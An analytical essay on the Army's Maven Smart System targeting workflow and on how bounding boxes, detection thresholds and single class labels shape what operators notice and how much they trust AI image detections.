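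At this point the software has proposed a location and a class, and a person has to decide whether they are right. CSIS writes that analysts remain responsible for reviewing and validating the labels, and that MSS makes this quick and straightforward. Probasco describes software that highlights images for intelligence analysts to review. *The Brain of the Battlefield* (Blanco, 2026) describes algorithms at the Army's V Corps that flag enemy vehicles and equipment in thousands of hours of video, which spares analysts most of the scanning. These accounts establish that analysts are supposed to review the software's output, but not how long a review takes, what the analyst can consult besides the image, or how often analysts reject a label.

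There is some evidence that operators don't accept everything the system shows them. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed and had worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also disabled algorithms when they noticed a drop in accuracy. Switching off a model is a blunt form of appropriate reliance, since it discards correct detections along with wrong ones, but it shows that some users had learned when to distrust the model.

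Other findings may reach commanders without any review. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* quotes NGA's director, Whitworth, as predicting that by June 2026 Maven would send combatant commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, with no human involvement in producing or distributing it. These intelligence products are not target nominations, but a commander who has already read that there are launchers at a site may look differently at the boxes an analyst later sends up.

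The next step in the demonstration is target nomination, the formal proposal to consider an object for attack. Stanley described it as "left click, right click, left click". The first click presumably selects the boxed vehicle. The second opens a menu, and the third chooses "Nominate to board". Stanley said the object then "magically" becomes a detection. The model had already detected it, so he meant that it becomes an entry in the targeting workflow.

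In this sequence, a person has to nominate the vehicle, and if nobody clicks, it stays a box on the video. In Patriot's automatic mode, by contrast, a shot went ahead unless somebody stopped it. But the captions go straight from the box to the menu, with no separate screen for validating the label. If an operator works that way in practice, the same three clicks both confirm the label and propose attacking the object. An analyst may have validated the label earlier, in a step Stanley didn't show.

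The nominated vehicle becomes a card on a target board, a layout borrowed from office software for tracking tasks. Flecto's captions list seven columns:

- Deliberate
- Dynamic
- Pending pairing
- Paired
- In execution
- Pending BDA
- Complete

Planners work up "deliberate" targets in advance, while "dynamic" targets come up too late for that. "Pairing" means matching a target with something to strike it, and BDA is battle damage assessment. Each column stands for a decision, and the card moves right as people make each one.

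Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023), a brochure for the company's target-board software, gives more detail about what a card can hold. Blanco lists Target Workbench among the applications V Corps uses with Maven, though the software may have changed since 2023. Users can attach detections, photographs and documents to a target. The board can warn them that intelligence is getting old, and it can bring in the no-strike list, which names places and people that forces must not attack. An "Activities" log lists changes to the target, such as moves between columns.

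Units can also rename and rearrange the columns and decide who sees which. In the brochure's example, an imagery analyst sees only "In Investigation" and "Sent for Approval". A unit with those two columns has assigned someone to investigate after nomination. None of the seven columns in Stanley's demonstration is named for investigation, although "Deliberate" could include it.

### Choosing a weapon and approving the strike

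Once a target is waiting for a pairing, the software ranks the aircraft, vehicles and other assets that could strike it. Flecto's captions list five criteria: AGM match, time to target, distance, fuel and munitions. "AGM" probably stands for attack guidance matrix, a commander's table of which kinds of target to attack, when and with what. Users set the weight of each criterion with a slider. Giving more weight to time to target, for instance, would tend to move a nearby vehicle above a better-armed one farther away. A setting called "Continuous Optimization" updates the recommendations as the situation changes.

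In the demonstration, the top match was STRYKER1, apparently an armored vehicle, 4 minutes and 23 seconds from the target. It had a .50-caliber machine gun and 750 rounds. The officer has to compare the options and select one. CSIS says the user can then order the strike and watch its effects through the surveillance feeds.

None of the five criteria measures how certain anyone is about what the target is. If the model labels a bus as a military truck and an analyst does not correct it, the software will find the best available weapon for a military truck. The attack guidance matrix could make this worse, because any match based on target type would use the wrong label.

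The number of people who must approve the strike depends on the unit. Probasco describes a request that goes up the chain of command. According to Palantir's brochure, a customer can set which approvals a sensitive target needs. Palantir's software can shorten the last steps considerably. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports from interviews with the company in May 2026 that parts of the platform behind MSS can be automated up to the point where a person approves the target and the software connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targets and passed them on from a phone or tablet. In another example, the software sent a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile.

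Palantir's head of UK defence, Polly Scully, told Rozouvan that a human stays in the loop and that the military decides how much to automate, within the law. That can describe very different arrangements, from a colonel who studies the video for ten minutes before approving to a soldier who approves by tapping a phone.

The last screen records the damage. In the demonstration, its panel read "Destroyed >95%", "Functionally destroyed >95%" and "No collateral damage >95%". The captions don't explain the percentages. The third makes sense only as a confidence level, so the first two are probably confidence levels too, not the share of the vehicle destroyed. It isn't clear whether a person or the software entered them. Probasco describes analysts examining the damage and MSS storing their assessments, which suggests that a person makes the judgment, at least in the version she studied.

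### One system instead of eight or nine

Stanley's main claim for MSS was that all of this used to take "eight or nine systems, where humans were literally moving detections left and right". His count varies. In May he wrote to Congress about analysts turning between "eight disconnected screens", and in September he told a conference that MSS had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems. Different units probably had different software, but nobody seems to dispute that there were several systems.

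On the favorable reading, MSS removed the need to copy data between systems by hand. Before it, an analyst who found a vehicle in one system had to enter its position in another, look up friendly forces in a third, and perhaps put the result on a PowerPoint slide. Any of these steps could introduce a wrong digit or an outdated position, and Probasco describes the manual process as full of inefficiencies and potential errors. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that his people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it.

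*Kill chain*, an essay in the newsletter Artificial Bureaucracy, treats the same change as a loss. It draws on the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's idea of friction, the errors and contradictions that keep operations from going to plan. It argues that commanders learn to judge contradictory reports by working through them, and that a process without friction takes away the time to learn this. The worry about the target board is that it removes transfers between systems, each of which gave another person a reason to look at the vehicle and perhaps notice that it was a bus.

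However, retyping coordinates doesn't check them, since someone can do it all night without opening the image. The essay's own historical example also fits its argument poorly. Marc Garlasco, who ran high-value targeting for the Pentagon during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, recommended fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders, and none killed its intended target. The essay attributes this to the speed of the process. But it also uses the 2003 invasion as its example of the old way of working, with roughly two thousand people in the targeting process, and those people didn't catch the errors. The intelligence was wrong from the start, so reviewing it again might not have helped.

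The disagreement is largely about what happens to the time that MSS saves. If gathering the data takes half an hour instead of 58 minutes, an analyst could spend the time saved studying the vehicle or processing more vehicles. The Army's stated ambitions point towards processing more. Probasco reports that a Scarlet Dragon targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war, and that Army leaders hoped to reach a thousand decisions an hour. *Kill chain* calculates that this would give each of the 20 people 72 seconds per decision. If two people look at every target, each has 36 seconds.

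The thousand decisions an hour were a goal, not a measurement of actual operations. Probasco writes that the decisions were to be "high-quality" and include dismissing targets as well as choosing them. Dismissing an obvious tractor takes a few seconds, which would leave more time for doubtful cases. Even so, that rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that most of the time saved goes into closer inspection.

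A single system could still make checking easier. The person looking at the card can consult the video, the map and the no-strike list without walking to another terminal to see what the first analyst saw. Determining which reading is more accurate would require counts of the mistakes people caught, and the mistakes they introduced, while moving detections between the old systems.

### What language models add

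MSS also has language-model functions, which users reach through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). Anthropic's Claude, the first model from a leading AI company on the classified networks where MSS runs, has powered these functions. In 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused contract terms allowing "any lawful use" of Claude. The Pentagon also told its vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the label in court. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear which of these models, if any, would run in MSS.

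Language models' most relevant use here is to summarize detections. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at NGA, told the journalist Katrina Manson that a language model can take in thousands of detections and identify patterns across time. It can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. In an example Palantir published in March 2026, MSS passed detections from drone sensors to an AIP agent, a language-model assistant with access to the data, which recommended next steps. An anonymous NGA official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, in addition to a tenfold gain from computer vision. During the Iran war, Pentagon users went through 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*.

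Analysts need help reviewing thousands of detections. Someone with 5,000 detections from a month of video is unlikely to notice that one launcher leaves its shed every Thursday, but a model that processes all of them might detect the pattern. It might also flag that the same vehicle was labeled a "truck" on Monday and a "launcher" on Tuesday, which would warn the analyst that the label may be unreliable.

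A summary puts another layer between the operator and the image. At its lower threshold, the invented aid from earlier marked 141 vehicles as missile launchers when only 46 of them were. A language model that reported "141 launchers in the area" would have summarized the detections accurately but overstated the number of launchers about threefold. An operator looking at the map can open a box and see that the vehicle is a bus, but someone reading the summary can do so only if the software links it to the boxes behind it. CSIS's account of the AIP tools doesn't mention whether it does. A language model can also add errors by miscounting or misreading the records.

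These tools also take work to set up. Major Jeffrey Wilson, an operations research officer at V Corps, told Blanco that AI systems need defined inputs, parameters and supporting data that fit how the unit operates, and that without them the output may be "inconsistent or not actionable". He was speaking about AI tools in general, but the point applies to summaries of detections. Someone has to decide, for example, whether "vehicles near the bridge" means within 50 meters or within two kilometers.

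### Which features are publicly visible

The public demonstrations and documents show some of what an operator would need to judge a detection. In the table, "silent" means that these sources don't show whether MSS has the feature.

| Feature | Public material | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Single class label | Shown in part | CSIS describes models that label objects and analysts who validate the labels. It doesn't specify whether a box can carry more than one label. |
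| Confidence score | Silent | *Kill chain* mentions "confidence intervals" in the systems underneath, but not whether operators see them. |
| Alternative labels | Silent | The demonstration ranks alternatives for the weapon. |
| History | Shown for the target, silent for the label | Palantir's log records column moves and damage entries. The brochure doesn't mention changes of label or score. |
| Source sensor | Shown in part | A box on drone video reveals its own source, and users can switch data feeds on and off. It is unclear whether a mark on the map names its sensor or model. |
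| Who validated the label | Silent | The board has approvals and a log of changes. The brochure doesn't specify whether the log names the person who confirmed the label. |

None of this material shows that any of the six features is missing. In the entry for the score, the essay's "confidence interval" probably means an ordinary confidence score, since classifiers normally produce a single number for each class, not a range around an estimate. The only percentages in Flecto's captions are on the damage panel and concern the result of the strike.

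The table shows a difference in how the system presents weapons and labels. For weapons, the designers ranked the options, listed the criteria and let the user change the weights, so they evidently know how to present an uncertain recommendation as one of several. The screens they have shown don't do this for labels, though other screens may.

MSS also adapts its interface to the user's role and clearance, so no single demonstration shows what every user sees. An analyst validating labels might see the scores and the alternatives, while the officer who approves the strike gets a card like the one in Stanley's demonstration, where the target's name was "Computer Vision Detection".

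## Bounding boxes and where operators look

Stanley's demonstration of MSS begins with a box that the software has drawn around a vehicle on drone video. The box quickly directs the analyst's eyes to that vehicle, but it can also make the analyst less likely to notice a second vehicle without a box. Psychologists have studied this side effect since the 1990s, mostly in radiology and in simulated military searches.

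People see fine detail only near the center of their gaze, so searching a large image means moving the eyes from place to place. An analyst looking for missile launchers without an aid might follow the roads or check the edges of a wood. A bright box around a vehicle stands out from its surroundings and can draw the analyst's eyes away from that search plan. The analyst reaches the boxed vehicle sooner but may look at the rest of the image less often, or stop searching after checking the last box. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (Gardony et al., 2022) cites medical research in which marks on an image led doctors to end a search too early, especially when what they were looking for was rare.

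### Cues in simulated military terrain

In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998), 16 people, half of them military, searched hilly terrain in a virtual-reality room for tanks, soldiers and land mines. For half of the targets, an arrow pointed towards the target and turned into a reticle, or aiming mark, when the target came into view. The terrain sometimes also contained a nuclear device, and the researchers had told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else.

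The arrows and reticles helped people find the expected targets but drew their attention away from the nuclear device. Participants must have known the device was important, since their instructions ranked it above the tanks. The effect, which researchers call attentional tunneling, was weaker when the reticle lay over the target than when the symbols stayed in the middle of the display. A bounding box is more like the reticle over the target, which had the weaker effect, because it surrounds the object on the image.

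In Yeh and Wickens's *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), 16 military personnel piloted a simulated drone and searched for camouflaged targets. The cues were either always right or right 75% of the time. They again helped participants find expected targets and hurt their detection of unexpected ones, but both effects were smaller when the cues were less reliable. Presumably, people look around more after seeing an aid make mistakes. If so, improving an aid makes the operator less likely to catch the objects it still misses.

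More realistic terrain also made participants rely more on the cues when the cues were reliable. But *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000) reports that realism did not directly affect trust in the display. Asking operators whether they trust their boxes may therefore be a poor way to measure how much they depend on the boxes.

These experiments had 16 participants each, so they are better evidence that tunneling exists than of how large it is. But unexpected objects are common in real work. Nicoll (2024) points out in *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* that operational searches rarely have one well-defined target and that the instruction may be as vague as "search for any weapon".

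The position of the cue matters too. John Graybeal and his co-authors had soldiers search scenes with perfect cues, with cues that missed the threat by various angles, and with no cues. The cues helped substantially, but imprecise placement had negative effects. A badly placed bounding box could have similar effects.

### What doctors miss outside the marks

Radiologists have worked with computer-drawn marks for decades. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) reviews experiments on such marks. In a 1993 experiment, radiology residents briefly inspected chest x-rays on which a circle marked one region. The tumor was in the circle on only half of the trials, so the circle gave no useful information about whether one was present. The residents still got better at judging what was inside the circle and worse at finding tumors outside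 it.

In a 2012 laboratory study by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, people looked for a letter T among L's on a cloudy background that resembled a mammogram. A simulated aid marked 75% of targets and had a false-positive rate of 10%. When the clouds obscured the letters, the marks made people more sensitive to targets at marked locations and less sensitive to targets elsewhere. Eye tracking showed that they had searched a smaller area. This is the most direct evidence of the mechanism because it connects the missed targets to where people looked.

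A wrong mark can be worse than none. Kneusel and Mozer cite a 2004 experiment in which marking the wrong location led to twice as many missed targets as marking nothing. If an aid mistakenly boxes a tractor, the analyst spends seconds dismissing the box, which may also draw attention away from an unboxed launcher across the road.

Quicker detection doesn't always shorten the whole task, either. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes an eye-tracking study in which the marks drew doctors' attention to polyps on colon scans sooner, but the doctors then took longer to interpret the scans. A large study of radiologists in ordinary hospital practice, which Kneusel and Mozer also cite, found that the marks did not improve the accuracy of mammogram readings on any measure.

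### Fifty launchers among 10,000 vehicles

Suppose an aid examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are launchers. It finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other vehicles. That makes 45 correct boxes and about 100 wrong ones, so only 31% of the 145 boxes contain a launcher, even though the aid has classified about 99% of the vehicles correctly.

Both percentages are accurate, and a buyer who hears only one could badly misjudge the aid. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, notes that earlier meta-analyses found automation helpful above about 70% reliability and harmful below it, but cautions against applying this figure to target search without further study. Our aid's reliability is well above 70% if we count vehicles and well below it if we count boxes.

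The boxes also divide the vehicles into two groups with very different proportions of launchers. Overall, one vehicle in 200 is a launcher, but the proportion is almost one in three among boxed vehicles and only about one in 2,000 among the rest. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), who studied searches for cancer in mammograms, cite earlier findings that people miss far more targets when targets are rare. The aid therefore makes launchers easier to find among the boxed vehicles and harder to find among the rest.

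At 30 seconds each, the operator can check 145 boxes in a little over an hour. Checking all the other vehicles at five seconds each would take nearly 14 hours and find at most five launchers. Ignoring the unboxed vehicles is therefore a sensible use of time, and it would be unfair to call it automation bias, since the aid is meant to save people those 14 hours. But any launchers the aid missed may be the ones under nets or of an unfamiliar type.

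The harm from the narrower search depends on the quality of the aid. Suppose an operator working alone would find 30 of 50 launchers. With the aid, the operator correctly confirms 95% of the boxed launchers but spots only 20% of the unboxed ones. If the aid boxes 45 launchers, the operator finds about 44 in total. If it boxes only 25, the total falls to about 29, slightly fewer than the operator would find alone.

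Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern among board-certified radiologists in 2001, according to Kneusel and Mozer. Marks helped when they covered 90% of the targets, with an average of one false mark for every two images. When fewer targets were marked or there were more false marks, the radiologists did worse than without marks, mainly because they missed more of the unmarked targets.

### Moving the threshold

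The middle row below shows the aid just described, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates for the same aid at other thresholds.

| Threshold | Launchers boxed | False boxes | All boxes | Share of boxes that are right | Time to check at 30 seconds each | Launchers without a box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 35 | 20 | 55 | 64% | 0.5 hours | 15 |
| Middle | 45 | 100 | 145 | 31% | 1.2 hours | 5 |
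| Low | 49 | 498 | 547 | 9% | 4.6 hours | 1 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds 90 boxes and 10 launchers, or nine boxes to check for each extra launcher. Lowering it from middle to low adds about 400 boxes and four launchers, or 100 boxes for each. An analyst with one shift to cover the area might reasonably accept the first trade and refuse the second. The calculation also assumes that the analyst judges the 500th box as carefully as the fifth, which is optimistic. NUI Lab's *AR visual search and cognitive load* describes a project for the Office of Naval Research on how cue density affects search time and errors, but gives no figures yet.

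Operators see only one side of this trade-off, the false boxes, and after a week of dismissing tractors they may ask for a higher threshold. The display will then seem to improve, because it will have fewer boxes and a larger share of them will be right. But ten more launchers will no longer be boxed, and nobody will know unless one of them turns up some other way.

Random spot checks are of limited help. At the middle setting, a random sample of 1,000 unboxed vehicles would have a 59% chance of containing none of the five missed launchers, so finding none would be weak evidence that the aid had missed none. Checking the detections that scored just below the threshold is likely to be more productive.

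### Hard boxes and graded highlighting

A box is either drawn or not, so a vehicle that barely passes the threshold gets the same outline as one that scores 0.99. Kneusel and Mozer call this "hard" highlighting and propose a "soft" alternative, which makes a patch of the image more conspicuous as the classifier's score rises. On their gray satellite photographs, places likely to contain a target appeared in deeper red and unlikely ones stayed gray, with the buildings and roads still visible through the tint.

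Kneusel and Mozer started with simple displays. In one experiment, 25 people looked for handwritten 2s in a grid of 100 digits, some of which a simulated classifier had made darker than others. Even a weak classifier, wrong 36% of the time at its balanced setting, helped slightly, cutting the time to find eight of the ten 2s from 11.4 seconds to 10.7. Kneusel and Mozer warn that they tried several analyses of these data. In a later experiment with 41 people and similarly weak classifiers, graded shading worked better than shading with only two levels.

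They then had volunteers search satellite photographs for McDonald's restaurants, with highlights from a real neural network. On small test patches, the network detected 89% of the restaurants and correctly rejected 99.5% of the other patches. But each photograph contained so many places to check that the network drew a median of six boxes, and no photograph contained more than one restaurant. In a photograph with six boxes, at least five were therefore wrong, so the false-alarm problem in the launcher example also occurs with a real system.

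When every photograph contained a restaurant, volunteers who tried both displays took an average of 5.2 seconds to find it with graded highlighting and 7.4 seconds with boxes. In a further experiment, 90 volunteers could also answer that there was no restaurant. They found 71% of the restaurants with graded highlighting, 63% with boxes and 44% with no highlights. Unlike the radiologists, they were no worse with boxes than without them at finding restaurants the classifier had scored below the threshold, so tunneling evidently doesn't occur in every search.

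The final experiment removed the buzzer that had warned volunteers about wrong clicks. Without it, they found 34% of the restaurants with graded highlighting, 29% with boxes and 18% unaided. Both kinds of highlight also led them to mark more places that weren't restaurants. On a measure that combines missed restaurants and wrong clicks, graded highlighting was only marginally better than boxes. Volunteers with either kind of highlight did better than both unaided people and the classifier alone, a result called complementary performance.

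Graded highlighting did better in these comparisons partly because it showed more detections. The boxes marked only detections scoring above 0.5, while the red tint also marked weaker ones. Boxes with a lower threshold might have narrowed the gap, but they probably wouldn't have closed it, because graded highlighting also helped volunteers in the earlier 90-person experiment find restaurants that scored above 0.5. The volunteers were online workers with little experience of satellite photographs, and Kneusel and Mozer leave open how much experts would gain.

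### The Army's trial of a soft glow

Larkin, Geuss and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory took up the idea for soldiers' weapon sights and head-up displays. In the *DSIAC Journal* (2020), they recommended a glow around each person the aid detects, brighter as the probability of a threat rises. They were concerned that a display with two categories might flip from "threat" to "nonthreat" and back when someone carrying a rifle walks behind a bush. Such flicker attracts the eye and can distract a soldier from something more important. A glow that changes gradually should avoid this.

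Gardony and colleagues compared yellow boxes, a soft yellow glow and no highlights in a virtual-reality checkpoint task. Each of the 40 participants, all male soldiers, did the task under all three conditions. In each trial, a soldier in friendly or enemy camouflage walked towards the participant among civilians, and the participant had to decide whether to shoot him or let him pass. Participants also had to report any civilian who appeared in a nearby window. When highlights were on, the simulated aid typically marked three or four civilians in view by mistake, as well as the soldier.

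Neither kind of highlight helped participants notice the approaching soldier sooner or tell friends from enemies more accurately. There was little sign of tunneling either, since participants reported about 88% of the civilians in the windows, with no notable difference between the displays. The average frustration score was highest with the glow, at 45, compared with 38 with boxes and 36 with no highlights. Several participants said the glow made their eyes uncomfortable, and Gardony and colleagues suspect that its grainy rendering produced the kind of flicker it was meant to prevent.

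This experiment is a fair warning about putting soft highlights on moving images, but a weak test of graded highlighting. The glow did not vary with the classifier's confidence, so participants got the soft appearance without the extra information. The approaching soldier could start from only four places, so a cue could save little search time. He was always highlighted in the highlighted trials, so they could not test whether participants would miss an unmarked soldier. Larkin and colleagues had recommended that evaluations include unmarked targets.

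So far, the evidence for graded highlighting is stronger for still images, such as satellite photographs, than for video. Gardony and colleagues suggest keeping the box for moving scenes and showing the uncertainty beside it. The choice is becoming a practical one for small units, because the Army is working to add aided target recognition to squad drones, according to its *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*.

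### Showing weak detections on request

Another option is to keep ordinary boxes and let the operator call up the detections below the threshold. An analyst would check the ordinary boxes, then press a key to see the weaker detections in part of the image.

Analysts need to be able to lower the threshold in only part of the area. Across all 10,000 vehicles, lowering it from the middle setting to the low one adds about 400 boxes, of which 1% are right. If a report places launchers near a certain depot, where one vehicle in ten is a launcher, about 18% of the extra boxes there would be right. The report makes those weak detections worth checking, although the detector is no more accurate than before.

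Some evidence from medicine supports this. Kneusel and Mozer cite evidence that doctors discriminate better with systems that give a suspicion score on request than with conventional marks. They also describe a 2004 experiment in which marks impaired radiologists' performance when shown with the image, but had little effect when shown after the radiologist's own first interpretation.

An on-request display only helps if the operator thinks to ask for it. Operators who assume the boxes are complete most need to press the key, but they see no reason to. A count of the hidden detections, which some drone-video formats make possible, could remind them.

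The aid could also respond to where the operator looks. *Attention allocation aid for visual search* (Deza, Peters and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that uses eye tracking and measurements of how well people detect targets across their field of view to manage how long they search each simulated aerial image. The system made search more efficient without making decisions less accurate. Such a system could in principle warn an analyst who had looked only inside the boxes, though looking at an area doesn't guarantee noticing what is there.

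### The meaning of box color

Larkin and colleagues chose yellow as a starting point for the color that means "look here". Soldiers might confuse red with the aiming mark in a sight and green with foliage, and some color-blind people have trouble with both. Yellow had also worked in earlier Army-relevant experiments, though only in indoor simulators.

In the scheme reported for MSS, by contrast, yellow means "potential target" and blue means friendly or protected. The detector's score covers only the label "truck", not which of these the truck is. If software colors every detected truck yellow, the analyst may not realize that nobody has judged whether the trucks are potential targets.

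People may already lean towards seeing a threat. In Gardony and colleagues' experiment, half of the approaching soldiers were friendly, but participants classified 58% of all the soldiers as enemies. They misjudged 31% of the friendly soldiers and only 15% of the enemy ones. The yellow highlights didn't cause this, since the error rates were similar without them. But those highlights were the same for friend and enemy. A color that meant "potential target" would push participants further towards mistaking friends for enemies, which was already their more common error.

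Even a box in a neutral color can be a clue to identity if the detector works better on some objects than on others. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, Reiner and colleagues gave 28 soldiers an aid that was more likely to detect one identity than another, because the highlight might then serve as such a clue. Suppose a detector boxes 90% of enemy trucks and 40% of friendly ones. If the two are equally common, 69% of boxed trucks are enemy trucks, but if friendly trucks are nine times as common, only 20% are. An operator who learned in the first situation that a box usually means an enemy would be dangerously wrong in the second.

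A safer design would give every unreviewed detection the same neutral outline and change it only when a person or a separate source, such as a friendly unit's position report, identifies the object's status. The operator could then see which detections had been assessed. Marking friendly forces in blue is easier to justify than marking potential targets in yellow, provided the blue is based on such a report. The lack of a report is not evidence enough to treat a truck as hostile.

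Brightness can cause the same confusion. Larkin and colleagues propose using one graded highlight to show how certain the threat or the classification is, and say it could also show priority. They favor a single cue because separate features take up more of a soldier's working memory. But on a single scale, an ambulance in plain view, which is easy to classify and not a threat, could appear as bright as a half-hidden launcher that is hard to classify but urgent.

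## Single class labels and objects outside the list

A bounding box marks where an object is, and the word beside the box names it. The software takes that name from a fixed list, and it usually picks one even when the right name isn't on the list.

### How one name wins

A classifier first computes a raw score for every class on its list. Many classifiers then convert the raw scores into shares that add up to 1, using a function called softmax:

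share of a class = e^(its raw score) ÷ the sum of e^(raw score) over all classes

Suppose an image gets raw scores of 9 for "truck", 6 for "bus" and 5 for "tractor". Softmax converts these to shares of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. A second image that matches everything on the list poorly gets 2, −1 and −2, but its shares are the same because softmax depends only on the gaps between the raw scores. An operator who sees "truck 0.94" can't tell which image produced it. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, write that a high share means that a class scored higher than the others on the list, not that the object belongs to it.

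A display with room for one label shows the highest-scoring class, even when its lead is small. If "truck" scores 0.35, "bus" 0.33 and "tractor" 0.32, the display shows "truck", although the other two classes together hold 65% of the total. Showing several labels would reveal the near-tie, whereas raising the threshold to 0.4 would remove the whole detection along with its doubtful label.

Some detectors score each class separately, so all the scores can be low at once, and many also learn a "background" class for everything that isn't a target. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) cites work by Dhamija and colleagues, who found that leading detectors with these features still often gave unfamiliar objects a known label with high confidence. A background class covers only the kinds of clutter in the training images. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions*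 (2017) points out that nobody can train a system to reject classes that are missing from its training data.

### What happens to a crane, a decoy and a haulier's truck

An aid whose list contains only cars, buses, cargo trucks and missile launchers has no correct label for a mobile crane driving past with its boom folded. The aid may label the crane a launcher, or it may draw no box around the crane because no class scores above the threshold. *OSAD* (2024) describes the same two errors in software that detects aircraft in radar images.

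*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) examined when detectors mislabel unfamiliar objects and when they miss them. Detectors located unfamiliar objects more easily if they resembled something on the list, but also mistook them for it more often. They more often missed objects unlike anything on the list. In one existing set of test photographs, a detector trained on road scenes drew no box in 59% of the images. The crane is therefore likely to get a box with the wrong name, while a hovercraft might get no box.

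Chen and colleagues tested the look-alike case with aircraft. They trained a classifier on 50 variants and then showed it 50 others. Of the pictures of unfamiliar variants that the classifier scored at 0.9 or more, a plain confidence cut-off accepted 87% as known aircraft. The same cut-off was strict enough to reject 47.5% of the pictures of variants the classifier had learned.

A better image model recognized more of the familiar aircraft but also let through more unfamiliar ones. With an older network, the system correctly named and accepted only 10% of the familiar aircraft, and it let through 48% of the unfamiliar aircraft that had been classified with high confidence. With the newer network, it accepted 50% of the familiar aircraft and let through 87% of the unfamiliar ones. A buyer who tested only on familiar aircraft would have seen a large improvement and missed the increase in errors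 on unfamiliar aircraft.

Decoys are built to look like real targets. *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) traces overconfidence to overlap between known and unknown classes in the features a network computes, and the builder of an inflatable launcher tries to maximize that overlap. A good classifier ought to label the decoy "launcher", since it looks like one in the picture. Developers can add "decoy" to the list of classes, but this helps only against decoys similar to those they have pictures of.

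If an army and a haulage company buy the same model of truck, the military and civilian trucks may have the same shape. An aid with "military truck" on its list but no civilian equivalent will tend to label both as military.

Longer lists and more training images reduce these errors but don't eliminate them. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes Arthur Holland Michel, of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who argues that real battlefields will always vary more than the limited data developers use to build and check a system.

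### Four claims in one word

Even a correct label can mislead if the operator reads too much into it. The word "launcher" in a box colored for potential targets may suggest answers to four separate questions:

- What type of object is it?
- Whose is it?
- What is it doing?
- May it lawfully be attacked?

An image classifier gives only an object's type. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of work on radar images, divides target recognition into detection, which locates an object, and classification, which gives its category. The survey uses an oil tanker as its example. Even a perfect classifier would not show who owns the tanker or where it is going. Military definitions also recognize this distinction. The Canadian report *Decision support for dismounted soldier systems* (2012) treats target identification as one part of "combat identification", along with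 awareness of the situation and a soldier's training, tactics and procedures.

Identifying an object's owner usually requires evidence from outside the image, such as a transponder's reply or a friendly unit's report of its position. AFCEA, an association for military communications, describes a Marine Corps system that lets a tank gunner pass over a vehicle once it shows up as friendly. If the system returns "unknown", the tank commander still has to establish that the vehicle is an adversary under the rules of engagement. Such systems also make mistakes. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* reports an experiment with 12 soldiers in which the reliability of an identification aid significantly affected how many friendly targets they engaged, but had no significant effect on how many threats they missed.

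How often a label is right also depends on whose vehicles or aircraft are in the area. When Patriot's software classified the Tornado as a missile in 2003, almost everything in the sky was friendly. Brookings, citing the Defense Science Board, reports nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of the war. If software had mislabeled one sortie in a thousand as a missile, it would have produced 41 false missiles alongside the nine real attacks.

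It takes time to observe what an object is doing. In a single frame, a launcher heading to a repair depot can look identical to one moving into a firing position.

Under the law of armed conflict, whether an object may be attacked depends partly on whether it makes an effective contribution to military action, whether attacking it offers a definite military advantage, and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. A bus taking soldiers to the front may be a lawful target, while a military truck marked and used as an ambulance is protected. An operator who assumed that a bus is always protected and a military truck is always a target would get both cases wrong, even though both labels were correct.

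### Letting the software answer "unknown"

The simplest way to allow for objects outside a closed list is to have the software display "unknown" when the top score is low, but this misses the high-scoring mistakes that Chen and colleagues found.

The paper's own method adds a check after the classifier proposes a class. Using the features the network computes, it compares the new image with the training images of that class. It tests whether the image is close enough to them, whether it is clearly closer to them than to any other class, and whether most of its nearest neighbors belong to that class. Only the weakest of the three results counts, so a strong result on one test can't make up for failing another. The method combines this result with a measure of how well the image fits the training data as a whole. The object is then accepted, marked as similar to a known class but without enough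 evidence, or marked as unlike anything known. A display could show the second outcome as "resembles a launcher, not confirmed", which is roughly what an analyst would want to know about our crane.

On the aircraft pictures, the method cut acceptance of high-confidence objects from outside the list from 87% to 7%, but it also rejected 70% of the listed aircraft. If an operator saw 1,000 aircraft, 50 of them of unlisted types, the software would label about 663 listed aircraft "unknown" at that rate. Even if it also caught all 50 unlisted aircraft, 13 of every 14 "unknown" labels would be wrong, and the operator would probably stop reading them within a day.

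This was a hard test because aircraft variants can differ in small details, and an aid with a few broad classes might do better. On photographs of birds, the method rejected 41% of the familiar species and accepted 20% of the high-confidence unfamiliar ones. The trade-off between these two errors remains, and developers who tune the method only on familiar objects won't see how many unfamiliar ones it accepts.

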